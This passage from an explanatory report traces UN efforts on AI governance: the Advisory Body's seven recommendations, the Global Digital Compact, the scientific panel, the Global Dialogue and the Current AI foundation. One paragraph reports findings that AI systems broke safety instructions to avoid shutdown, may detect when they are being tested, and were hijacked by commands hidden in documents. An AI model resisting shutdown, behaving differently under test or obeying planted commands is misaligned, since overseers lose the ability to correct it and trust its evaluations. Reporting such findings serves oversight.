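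The seven countries on every list are the members of the G7. Only they can sign a G7 statement, so no other country could have appeared on every list. The 118 countries are better evidence of exclusion. They included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western states.

That count is also out of date. At most 75 countries had joined any of the seven initiatives, and 90 states later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so at least 15 of those 90 had joined none of the seven. But a country that signs a nearly finished text has little influence over it, and the members cared about influence. They warned that if a few developers and their host countries governed AI, most people would live with its effects "without their having any say".

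The members called this the representation gap. A second problem, the coordination gap, arises when separate initiatives don't fit together. A company that sells hiring software in Kenya, Brazil and Japan might have to prove its "fairness" in three different senses, because standards bodies have no agreed definition of the word. The UN had a similar problem internally. The members listed 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, including the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Of these, 23 are binding, but someone still has to work out what they mean for AI. Another 29 documents deal specifically with AI, but none are binding.

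The implementation gap is the difference between commitments and results. The members wrote that compliance "rests on voluntarism" and that accountability is often absent, but they wrote more here about missing resources than about broken promises. They noted that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters is in a developing country. In a footnote, they said this is a rough proxy because most such clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs.

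### What the seven proposed bodies would do

The members made seven recommendations:

1. A scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, along with quarterly digests and special reports on new dangers. It would mostly assess other people's research.
2. A policy dialogue would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year to compare how they govern AI. States could also share, if they wished, AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.
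3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, debate their quality and identify gaps.
4. A capacity development network would link training and computing centres, ideally with one or two in each region. A researcher in Senegal who wanted to build a model of crop diseases could book time on a shared computer and get help from the centre's trainers.
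5. A global fund for AI would collect money and gifts in kind, such as computing time, and use them to provide shared computers, data sets and models for countries that could not afford their own.
6. A global AI data framework would set out common principles for the data that AI systems learn from. It would also offer model contracts and "data trusts", in which trustees control access to data on behalf of the people who supply it.
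7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and coordinate the UN's own work on AI.

None of these bodies could give orders to governments or companies. The fund would come closest to having authority, since its board could decide who received support, but it could distribute only what donors gave. The members estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including gifts in kind, which was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. Even that may have been hopeful, since the private sector had given a total of $83,155 since 2017 to the UN's existing Joint SDG Fund, which pays for work on the UN's development goals.

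The members hoped the data framework would encourage "fair compensation" for people whose data companies use to train AI. But they did not propose a new right to payment, and they said the outcome need not be binding law.

### The limits that the members set

The members said they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, so they concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks. In May 2024 they therefore surveyed 348 experts about the following 18 months. Seventy-four per cent were concerned or very concerned about growing harm from unequal control and ownership of AI, while fewer than half felt that way about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own. A later survey asked about 120 experts about AI's benefits. Roughly two in three expected AI to do nothing to reduce inequality within or between countries over the next three years.

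These answers support the members' view that the benefits will not spread by themselves. But a survey about the next 18 months or three years provides little evidence about benefit distribution or long-term AI values. On values, the members said only that AI governance should be based on the UN Charter, human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the UN's development goals.

They were just as careful about the fund, which was meant to put "a floor under the AI divide". They said it would not guarantee access to computing power that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire". Their example was a shared facility for training small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language. Such a model would be useful, but a country that had one would still have to buy the most advanced AI from abroad. The members also worried repeatedly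 about the economic power of a few companies, but they left competition policy to national and regional authorities.

### The agency that they did not recommend

The terms of reference of the UN's AI Advisory Body allowed it to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" for an international AI agency. The members discussed the idea at length near the end of their report and decided not to recommend an agency for the time being.

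The agency they described would have powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. The members called such functions "harder" than the others, and they are harder in that they would apply even to states and companies that did not want to cooperate. Monitoring would cover AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights. Verification would mean checking that states met their international obligations. The agency might also set safety standards, investigate incidents, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses of AI.

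The members named enforcement in their general description but left it out of the detailed list of functions a page later, where the nearest item is "coordinating accountability". They collected examples of enforcement from other fields. In civil aviation, states enforce common safety standards by restricting access to their markets. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty and relies on peer review and the fear of a bad reputation. The members did not choose between these methods or specify what would happen to a company that refused an inspection.

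The body's members suggested three developments that might justify an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain; the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state; and any sign of "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than humans. But they warned that a response to a threat that had already emerged might "come too late".

The advisory body proposed a "watching brief", under which experts would monitor emerging developments and the proposed panel could commission research. But it made nobody responsible for deciding when a threshold had been reached, and it left any formal process to the member states. In terms of the five parts of authority, the agency had a list of possible powers but no event that would reliably trigger it.

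The members gave two main reasons for not recommending an agency with these powers. The case for one "has not been made thus far", and governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The second reason concerns what governments were willing to pay for in 2024 rather than whether the world needs an agency, and the members acknowledged that they had considered what was achievable within a year. Comments on their interim report added the legal obstacle that states would have to accept treaty obligations before anyone could verify compliance. Some organisations the members consulted wanted more, including a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

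The members also doubted that the most popular model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, would suit AI. The agency helps states use nuclear energy peacefully, and in return they accept safeguards against its use in weapons. Nuclear technology depends on specific materials, and states control much of the supply. Companies as well as states control the most powerful AI, and the members expected AI weapons to be cheaper to build and easier to hide than nuclear ones.

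They still saw some value in the bargain, and wrote that a future mechanism might combine enforceable limits on AI with the "sharing of benefits as part of the bargain". A poor country that had accepted limits on its own use of AI could then claim benefits as something it was owed in return, rather than depending on donors' generosity as it would under the proposed fund.

Although the members set aside the idea of an agency, they close the report by calling the UN a possible vehicle for "a new social contract for AI". They promise that this contract "will ensure" a fair distribution of opportunities and keep the risks from falling on the most vulnerable or on future generations. In political philosophy, a social contract is usually an agreement to accept a common authority because everyone is better off under it. The seven recommendations include no such authority, so it is unclear who would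 ensure these outcomes.

A more charitable reading is that the recommendations are first steps towards a distant goal, the contract. The members said they had hesitated between the feasible and the ambitious and had "resolved to do both". Shared science and regular talks might well build the trust that a stronger institution would need, much as scientific assessments have helped climate negotiations. But the report doesn't explain how seven advisory and supporting bodies would lead to an enforceable contract.

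### What states adopted in the Compact

States adopted the Compact too soon after the final report for it to be a considered reply. Diplomats had been negotiating the text for months, and they knew what the advisory body's members thought from the interim report and regular briefings. An entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), says only that the recommendations "provided inspiration" for states.

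States made the AI chapter slightly less ambitious during the negotiations. In the UN's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, the fifth objective was to "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". In the adopted version, states aim to enhance the international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity, which leaves more room for governance elsewhere. The UN's *Global Digital Compact* is also cautious about benefits, with states saying that their cooperation "will aim to ensure" that the benefits of digital cooperation "are fairly distributed". They did not define a fair distribution, and the benefits of cooperation need not include the profits of AI companies.

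The Compact's commitments on AI follow the Advisory Body's recommendations fairly closely. States committed to a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and they called on standards organisations to work together. They promised partnerships to help developing countries with training, open models, data and computing power. They also asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing that took the proposed fund into account. Elsewhere in the Compact, they requested a working group on data and a proposal for a UN technology office. They did not take up the idea of an agency, but they could return to it at the review of the Compact planned for the General Assembly session that opens in 2027.

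On its website, the UN calls the Compact a "comprehensive global framework". The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes better data for development, welcomed parts of it but said it was "heavy on general statements and light on specifics". The results by December 2026 were uneven.

| Recommendation | What became of it by December 2026 | In what form |
|---|---|---|
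| Scientific panel | The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 | 40 experts, within the range that the Advisory Body proposed |
| Policy dialogue | The Dialogue held its first full meeting in July 2026 | A yearly meeting instead of two a year |
| AI standards exchange | Standards organisations launched it in July 2025 | An online database |
| Capacity development network | States promised partnerships in the Compact | A general commitment to capacity-building, without the proposed network |
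| Global fund for AI | Guterres was still seeking initial pledges in November 2026 | A proposal for a voluntary fund |
| Global AI data framework | A working group was still preparing its report in November 2026 | Talks on data governance in general |
| AI office | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened in January 2025 | A UN office for digital technology as a whole |

The network and the fund, which needed the most money and equipment, had made the least progress. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of processors, which would do much the same job as the missing network.

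### Standards, data and the UN's technology office

The standards exchange was set up quickly, probably because the organisations concerned could build it without waiting for states to vote or provide a new budget. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, traces the exchange to three paragraphs of the Compact. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) instead credits the Advisory Body's report. ITU and two other standards organisations, ISO and IEC, proposed a database at a summit in New Delhi in October 2024 and had it ready for a conference in Geneva the following July.

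According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the database began with standards from five organisations. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*, a summary of the launch event, puts the total at over 700 standards and technical reports. This figure is not directly comparable with the 117 standards the Advisory Body counted a year earlier, because it includes technical reports and covers more organisations. Users can find standards by industry and by the human activity an AI system automates, as ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* explains. A hospital in Peru buying diagnostic software could use the database to work out which tests to ask the seller about.

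Such a database does part of what the Advisory Body wanted. Its members also wanted companies, civil society and the scientific panel to debate the standards and find the gaps. Some of that may happen at the yearly summits that ITU, ISO and IEC now hold. In Seoul in December 2025, the three organisations pledged to "advance the well-being of humanity" through standards, according to ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four commitments, including considering the social effects of technology when writing standards and studying how standards relate to human rights. Companies can ignore the resulting standards unless a law or a customer requires them. A standard can also help show whether a system is reliable without affecting who earns money from it.

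States changed the data recommendation more when they adopted the Compact. The Advisory Body had recommended a framework for AI training data, and suggested that a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law could start the process. States instead asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) for a working group on data governance of every kind "as relevant for development". The group has 27 state and 27 non-state members, according to IISD's *Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels Established*.

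AI is therefore only one of the group's subjects. In a first draft of its progress report, the group wrote that AI systems "depend on data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability". The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which quotes the draft, still thought it worth preparing a brief on where AI could be added to the group's work.

The group's work has taken longer than planned. Its terms of reference, as revised by the secretariat of the CSTD (2025) in March 2025, allowed for at most five meetings, ending in April 2026. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, later announced an eighth meeting for November 2026. The progress report is still in preparation, but the General Assembly asked for it by its 81st session, which runs until September 2027, so the group has not yet missed that deadline.

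The working group's eventual report could affect how benefits are distributed, because the group's terms of reference call for detailed proposals on "equitable benefit-sharing mechanisms". If a company trained a medical model on Kenyan patients' records, for example, such a mechanism might entitle Kenyan clinics to a payment or to discounted use of the model. The Assembly's own request is weaker. UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* lists these topics only as ones the group's recommendations "may include". Any proposals will go to the Assembly, which cannot make a company pay. Still, the group has a written assignment to work out how people might share in the gains from data, and the summits gave no one a comparable task.

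The AI office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. It grew out of the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, which had housed the Advisory Body's small secretariat. The envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had been one of the 39 members, and ITU lists him as a speaker at the launch of the standards database and as an under-secretary-general from the new office. This continuity probably helps, since Gill knows what the members intended. But his office covers all digital technology, and its role is to coordinate the UN's work. Like the smaller office the members had proposed, it has no power over AI companies or the governments that host them.

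## What may the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue decide?

The Panel may decide what the evidence on AI shows, and the co-chairs of the Dialogue may decide what governments discuss for two days a year. Neither body can require a government or a company to do anything. Resolution 79/325, which has twelve numbered paragraphs, sets these limits, and its choice of verbs matters as much as it does in the summit texts. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, eleven months after states had promised in the Compact to create both bodies.

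### What the resolution allows

The UN General Assembly restricted the Panel and the Global Dialogue to civilian AI in the preamble to its resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) therefore left autonomous weapons out of its first report. The restriction is awkward to apply because an AI system that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an air-defence network. The Panel still wrote at length about such systems.

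Paragraph 1 sets up the Panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly asked them for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It gave them no laboratory and no right to inspect a company's models or demand its data. Each year they must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For instance, they may write that a tax on computing power would fall mostly on a few American firms, but they may not tell governments to introduce one. They may also form working groups, consult outside experts informally and publish thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The co-chairs can hear governments' views at an Assembly meeting up to twice a year, but the Panel doesn't have to change anything in response.

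Paragraph 4 sets up the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" among governments and other interested groups. The Assembly listed seven subjects, including safe AI systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source models. The list does not mention benefit distribution or the choice of long-term AI values. A delegate could still raise either, since the list includes AI's "social, economic, ethical" implications.

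The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developing country and one from a developed one. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards, which governments don't have to negotiate or adopt. The co-chairs can therefore report that many speakers called for a measure, but this doesn't commit any country to it.

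In paragraph 10, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", which in UN usage means that the regular budget will not grow to pay for them. In paragraph 11, it encouraged voluntary contributions and asked for these to be public. The secretariat has since thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund, and acknowledged that the Panel could not have done its work without them.

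### What states left out

The Assembly kept the Advisory Body's two-part design, with scientists in one forum and governments in the other, but it reduced how often each would report or meet.

| | Advisory Body's proposal, 2024 | General Assembly's decision, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30 to 50 | 40 |
| Regular reports | A yearly report and quarterly digests | One summary report a year |
| New dangers | Special reports | Thematic briefs on subjects that the Panel chooses |
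| Policy meetings | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| AI incidents | Voluntary sharing of incidents that had overwhelmed national agencies | No provision |

The Panel lost fairly little, since a thematic brief can do most of what a special report would have done. The loss in the last row is bigger. Suppose an AI agent disabled hospital computers in Ghana and the national cybersecurity agency couldn't work out how. Under the Advisory Body's plan, Ghana could have brought the case to a meeting within about six months, and another country might have recognised the pattern. Ghana's delegate can still describe the case at the Dialogue as a lesson learned, but the next meeting may be almost a year away, and nobody is assigned to collect such cases between meetings.

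The negotiators argued most about how involved governments should be in the scientists' work. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited way to guide the Panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and they mostly got their way. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General only to give "due consideration" to states' nominations.

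The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) suggested an Advisory Council that could revise the wording of reports and would approve the final version, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The aim was to win political support for the findings. States created no such council. Without one, governments have less opportunity to soften the findings than they do in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the summary line by line. But a government also finds it harder to dismiss a sentence it has approved, and no government has approved anything the Panel writes.

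States agreed more easily to keep technology companies and the UN itself at a distance. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations, so governments wanted them to provide only administrative and logistical help. Governments were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a working group of many agencies. That office still coordinates the secretariat, under Amandeep Singh Gill, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

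Governments could not agree on detailed principles for how the Panel should work and, in Oweke's words, "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency". The Panel's members had to work out their own rules while writing their first report. By contrast, in the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval.

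### Forty experts and a recorded vote

The UN took applications for the panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each of the 40 places. Under the resolution, no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Guterres's list had 19 women and 21 men. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and eight members come from Africa, which was almost absent from the AI initiatives the Advisory Body had counted.

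When the list reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. It called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, citing links to Russian state institutions. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members took no part, so about 60 per cent of the membership voted in favour.

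The United States objected rather late. When the Assembly created the two bodies one morning in August 2025, the United States could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution, but it let the text pass. That same morning it demanded a vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of post-Soviet countries, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes both decisions.

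Governments that welcomed the appointments wanted different things from the Panel. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs, in line with the rule that one must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Bengio already led the International AI Safety Report. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Over the next three months, the Panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the Panel on the content.

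The UN had announced an "inaugural annual report" for July, but the members released a preliminary report on 1 July. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) promised the first comprehensive report for 2027. The preliminary report shows signs of haste. In the executive summary, the members write that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, they put the figure at roughly 60 per cent, use 1940 as the baseline and refer only to jobs in the United States. The IPCC takes six or seven years over an assessment partly so that reviewers can catch small slips like this, though a seven-year cycle would be useless for AI.

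### Concentration, agents and governance in the preliminary report

The Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and those elsewhere 13. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with one company holding 80 per cent or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures those chips, and the American firm Nvidia designs AI chips.

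The figures on computing power cover only the machines that researchers know about, and they show where the machines are, not who uses them. A firm in Nairobi can rent time on a cluster in Virginia, but only while the owner and the American government allow it, and the members refer to "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar use of power, in which a US export-control directive in June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide. The US government imposed the suspension at its own discretion and lifted it in the same way after 18 days. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue could have ordered such a suspension.

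Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models in 2025, so they make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and who gets access to a model. The members also warn that dominant firms can charge inflated prices, and that countries that rely on taxing wages could run short of revenue if income shifts from workers to the owners of capital. The size of this shift is very uncertain. In cautious forecasts, AI adds less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from about 60 per cent towards zero.

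The findings on AI agents are the gloomiest. The members write that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some systems may also recognise when somebody is testing them, so a good result might show only that a system behaves well during tests. Outsiders can also make agents act against their users. Attackers who hid commands in the documents and code that programming agents read succeeded in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

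The members doubt that having a person check every step of an agent's work improves the outcome by itself. They would rather put people where a task is uncertain, raises ethical questions or produces results that no automatic test can check. They also want human oversight to be measurable, with stated expectations about when a person can intervene and reverse what an agent has done.

The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found that few come with any measure of whether they work. AI developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems and choose most of the test data that government experts see. As a result, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers also still define the risk thresholds at which they will hold back a model, without outside verification. Ministers in Seoul had planned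 to take up that task in 2024.

Policymakers face what the members call an "evidence dilemma": they can act early on limited evidence about a new danger, or wait for solid evidence and risk acting too late. The Panel cannot remove this dilemma, but regular briefs could somewhat strengthen the early evidence.

Despite the ban on prescription, the members give policy advice, though none of it is specific enough to be written directly into law. They write that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, that AI agents require action, and that a balanced approach would combine binding law with voluntary codes. They also call a UN platform a promising place for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists.

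### Gains and values in the preliminary report

In the chapter on the economy, the members write that "distribution is the unresolved core question" about the gains from AI. They ask who owns the chips, data centres and models, who determines access to them, and who captures the surplus, and they list these questions among those that "may warrant deeper study". They come closest to a remedy when they say that financing from many sources, including the fund that Guterres has proposed, may help countries pool what they need to develop AI, which would be capacity-building. The report contains no rule for distributing the gains, and it names neither a payer nor a recipient.

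The mandate explains this only in part. The Panel cannot recommend a levy on AI profits, but it could compare what different levies would raise, who would bear the cost and how much a country like Malawi would receive under different formulas. Economists routinely make such comparisons for carbon taxes without recommending one. The Panel is limited to synthesising existing research, and there may not be much of it yet, but a brief setting out the options would still be useful to governments.

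The Panel's members have named several subjects for future briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Distribution is not among them, and the brief they released in November 2026 dealt with capacity-building. But the list is open, and the Panel has offered to take on new tasks that member states set, so governments could ask for an analysis of distribution.

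The members describe the values in current AI models better than they describe any alternative. They write that AI models are not neutral because the models carry mostly English-speaking and Northern assumptions. Developers optimise their models for a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Some evidence suggests that language models reflect the ideology of their makers. One study across 37 countries found that models rate countries with tighter control of the media more favourably, possibly because state-controlled news ends up in the training data. If that explanation is right, a government can already influence the values of foreign AI systems without any international body's permission by filling the internet with its own material.

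The members write that governments "face the complex task" of bringing developers' commercial choices into line with the public interest. This suggests that governments should choose the values, but it does not settle whose view should prevail when the Saudi and Swedish governments disagree about what the public interest is. Elsewhere the members describe the alignment problem as AI behaviour that diverges from "human goals and values", which implies that humans share one set of them. For the long term they foresee agents that improve themselves, but they do not discuss what such agents should aim at.

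### Is the Panel independent?

The Panel can only persuade, so it needs readers to trust it. A week after the report came out, Tucker and colleagues argued that the Panel had not yet earned this trust. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism does not come from people who wanted the project to fail.

Tucker and colleagues object that the secretariat named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and did not separate cash from help in kind. Nor did the report include any declarations of the members' interests. The declarations matter because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture, but they want the Panel to be as open as the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations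 in a searchable database.

The resolution supports them more strongly on contributions than on declarations of interest. The Assembly required candidates to disclose their interests when they apply and to keep the information up to date, but it did not require anyone to publish it. It did ask for contributions to be made public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of donors without sums does not seem to achieve that.

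The critics also think the report hides disagreement. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", the same odd phrase the Advisory Body used in 2024, and readers again cannot tell which members had doubts, or about what. The criticism seems right for most of the report, and it is serious because the Panel describes documenting disagreements as part of its mandate. In the economics chapter, however, the members set out forecasts that differ by a factor of ten or more and explain some of the assumptions behind them.

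Tucker and colleagues probably exaggerate when they claim that the harms of existing AI systems receive much less thorough treatment than catastrophic risk. The Panel devoted one chapter to human rights and democracy and another to culture and child safety. But it published no method for choosing and ranking its subjects, so the critics are right that readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered judgement or merely who sits on the Panel.

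Under the rules, neither the Assembly nor the UN has to approve the Panel's reports, though the critics found it unclear whether governments could filter its findings. Governments can still influence the Panel indirectly, by withholding donations and by choosing the next members when the present terms end in February 2029.

### Two days in Geneva

Six months before the first Dialogue, the NYU Center on International Cooperation warned against "two days of scripted national statements" in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). The concern was reasonable, because if 163 delegations shared 14 hours of meeting time equally, each would get about five minutes and nobody else could speak. The centre advised the UN to treat the 2026 and 2027 meetings as a single process and to use the months between them to work on issues where governments seemed close to agreement.

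The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, began consulting in January. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions the co-chairs received came from Asia and Africa. IT-Online, a South African news site, quotes Tammsaar as saying that the meeting should "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. However, the Dialogue was only going to produce a summary, not a treaty like the Charter.

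The meeting opened on 6 July 2026 with the Panel's report. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, gives attendance as more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. The United States, which hosts three quarters of the computing power in the Panel's count, was absent, according to Aneja and Gupta.

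By September 2026 the co-chairs had published their summary, in which they observed "four areas of emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them:

- AI holds promise for development and people's lives if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions continue to shape which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
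- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform".

Hardly any government would object to these points, so the convergence has limited significance. In the second, the co-chairs call investment essential but don't say who should invest or how much. The fourth gives the UN only the role of host, which is probably the most that the participants would have accepted.

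A list of convergences also records disagreement poorly. The sharpest disagreement, over whether the UN should be doing this at all, could hardly come up because the main objector stayed away. Participants differed over how much they wanted from the process. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress on existing commitments. Many civil society groups wanted bans on some uses of AI.

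### What civil society made of it

Five coalitions of civil society groups published a joint assessment at the end of July, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the meeting an important start, but complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too little voice and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. Their requests included help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

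The coalitions asked the co-chairs to endorse bans or moratoria on uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Their examples included mass surveillance with biometric data, harmful social scoring and AI that makes it easier to build chemical or nuclear weapons. None of the four points of convergence mentions a ban. The coalitions also wanted "equitable value distribution" to become one of several non-negotiable standards for the whole AI industry. That is closer to benefit distribution than anything in the four points, although the coalitions did not specify how much should be shared or who should collect it either.

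Aneja and Gupta of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab are harsher. They argue that researchers and affected communities documented many of AI's harms long before Geneva, so another forum for describing them adds little. They also object to the assumption that more AI is good for poor countries. If a ministry in Zambia buys an unreliable AI system to sort welfare claims, the vendor profits even if the claimants don't benefit. In their view, neither the Dialogue nor the Panel did enough to identify the companies and governments responsible for particular harms.

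They want the Dialogue to move towards obligations and enforcement, which its present mandate does not allow. Governments would have to write a treaty or pass national laws, and the Assembly cannot impose either on them. Some of the other proposals would fit the existing rules, such as model clauses that a health ministry could put into a contract with an AI supplier, or regional meetings that help set the agenda. Their complaint that the Dialogue largely ignored AI in warfare is better directed at the Assembly, which had ruled the subject out.

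### What governments have to do in 2027

Paragraph 8 is the only paragraph in the resolution where the Assembly asked governments to reach an agreement through the Dialogue. The co-chairs of the second meeting will hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Other participants can send contributions, but only governments take part in the agreement.

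Each part of that phrase limits the possible outcome. "Priority areas" are subjects, so governments could fulfil the paragraph by agreeing that child safety and shared computing power deserve attention, without agreeing what to do about either. A "common understanding" has no fixed legal meaning and creates no duty by itself. The Assembly set no voting rule, but "agree" suggests consensus, which would give any participating government something close to a veto. The Assembly also did not say what happens if the consultations fail.

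Such texts can still be useful. In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. Nobody can enforce the norms, and states have broken them, but governments cite them as an agreed standard when they accuse one another of attacks. Later negotiators might similarly cite a common understanding that the gains from AI need a distribution rule, or that no single company should choose the values of the most powerful systems.

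Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, will have to find this agreement. The President of the General Assembly appointed them on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their meeting is in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report is meant to inform it. Agreement will not be easy, because governments split 79 to 57 in committee over Russia's resolution on AI in November 2026, and a consensus text would need both sides.

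The results then go to the review of the Compact, which will take place during the Assembly's 82nd session, opening in September 2027. In its FAQ on the Panel, the United Nations describes the second Dialogue as coinciding with that review, but governments will have at least four months after the New York meeting to finish, if they want the time.

During the same review, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms, but it does not have to. If it did nothing, both would probably carry on, since Panel members serve into 2029 and the decision to hold a yearly Dialogue has no end date. Opponents would need a majority to close them, and the United States found one ally in February 2026. Supporters could use the review to ask for a second meeting each year, a procedure for sharing information about AI incidents, or money from the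 regular budget. The Assembly has the power to grant all three.

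## What is Current AI, the foundation launched at the Paris summit?

Current AI funds and builds AI tools and data sets for public use. Unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, it has money to give away, and it doesn't need 193 governments to agree before it acts. It is the closest thing to a practical result of the Paris Statement.

Current AI was launched on 11 February 2025, during the summit. Its *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, the software company Salesforce, three American foundations (Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern) and the AI Collaborative. The AI Collaborative belongs to the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, which also helped pay for the Panel's secretariat. Eight more governments joined France as "country partners": Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco,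 Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. A few smaller companies, including Hugging Face and Sakana AI, appear only as "supporters". Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, took this as a sign that they had committed less money.

### How much money there is

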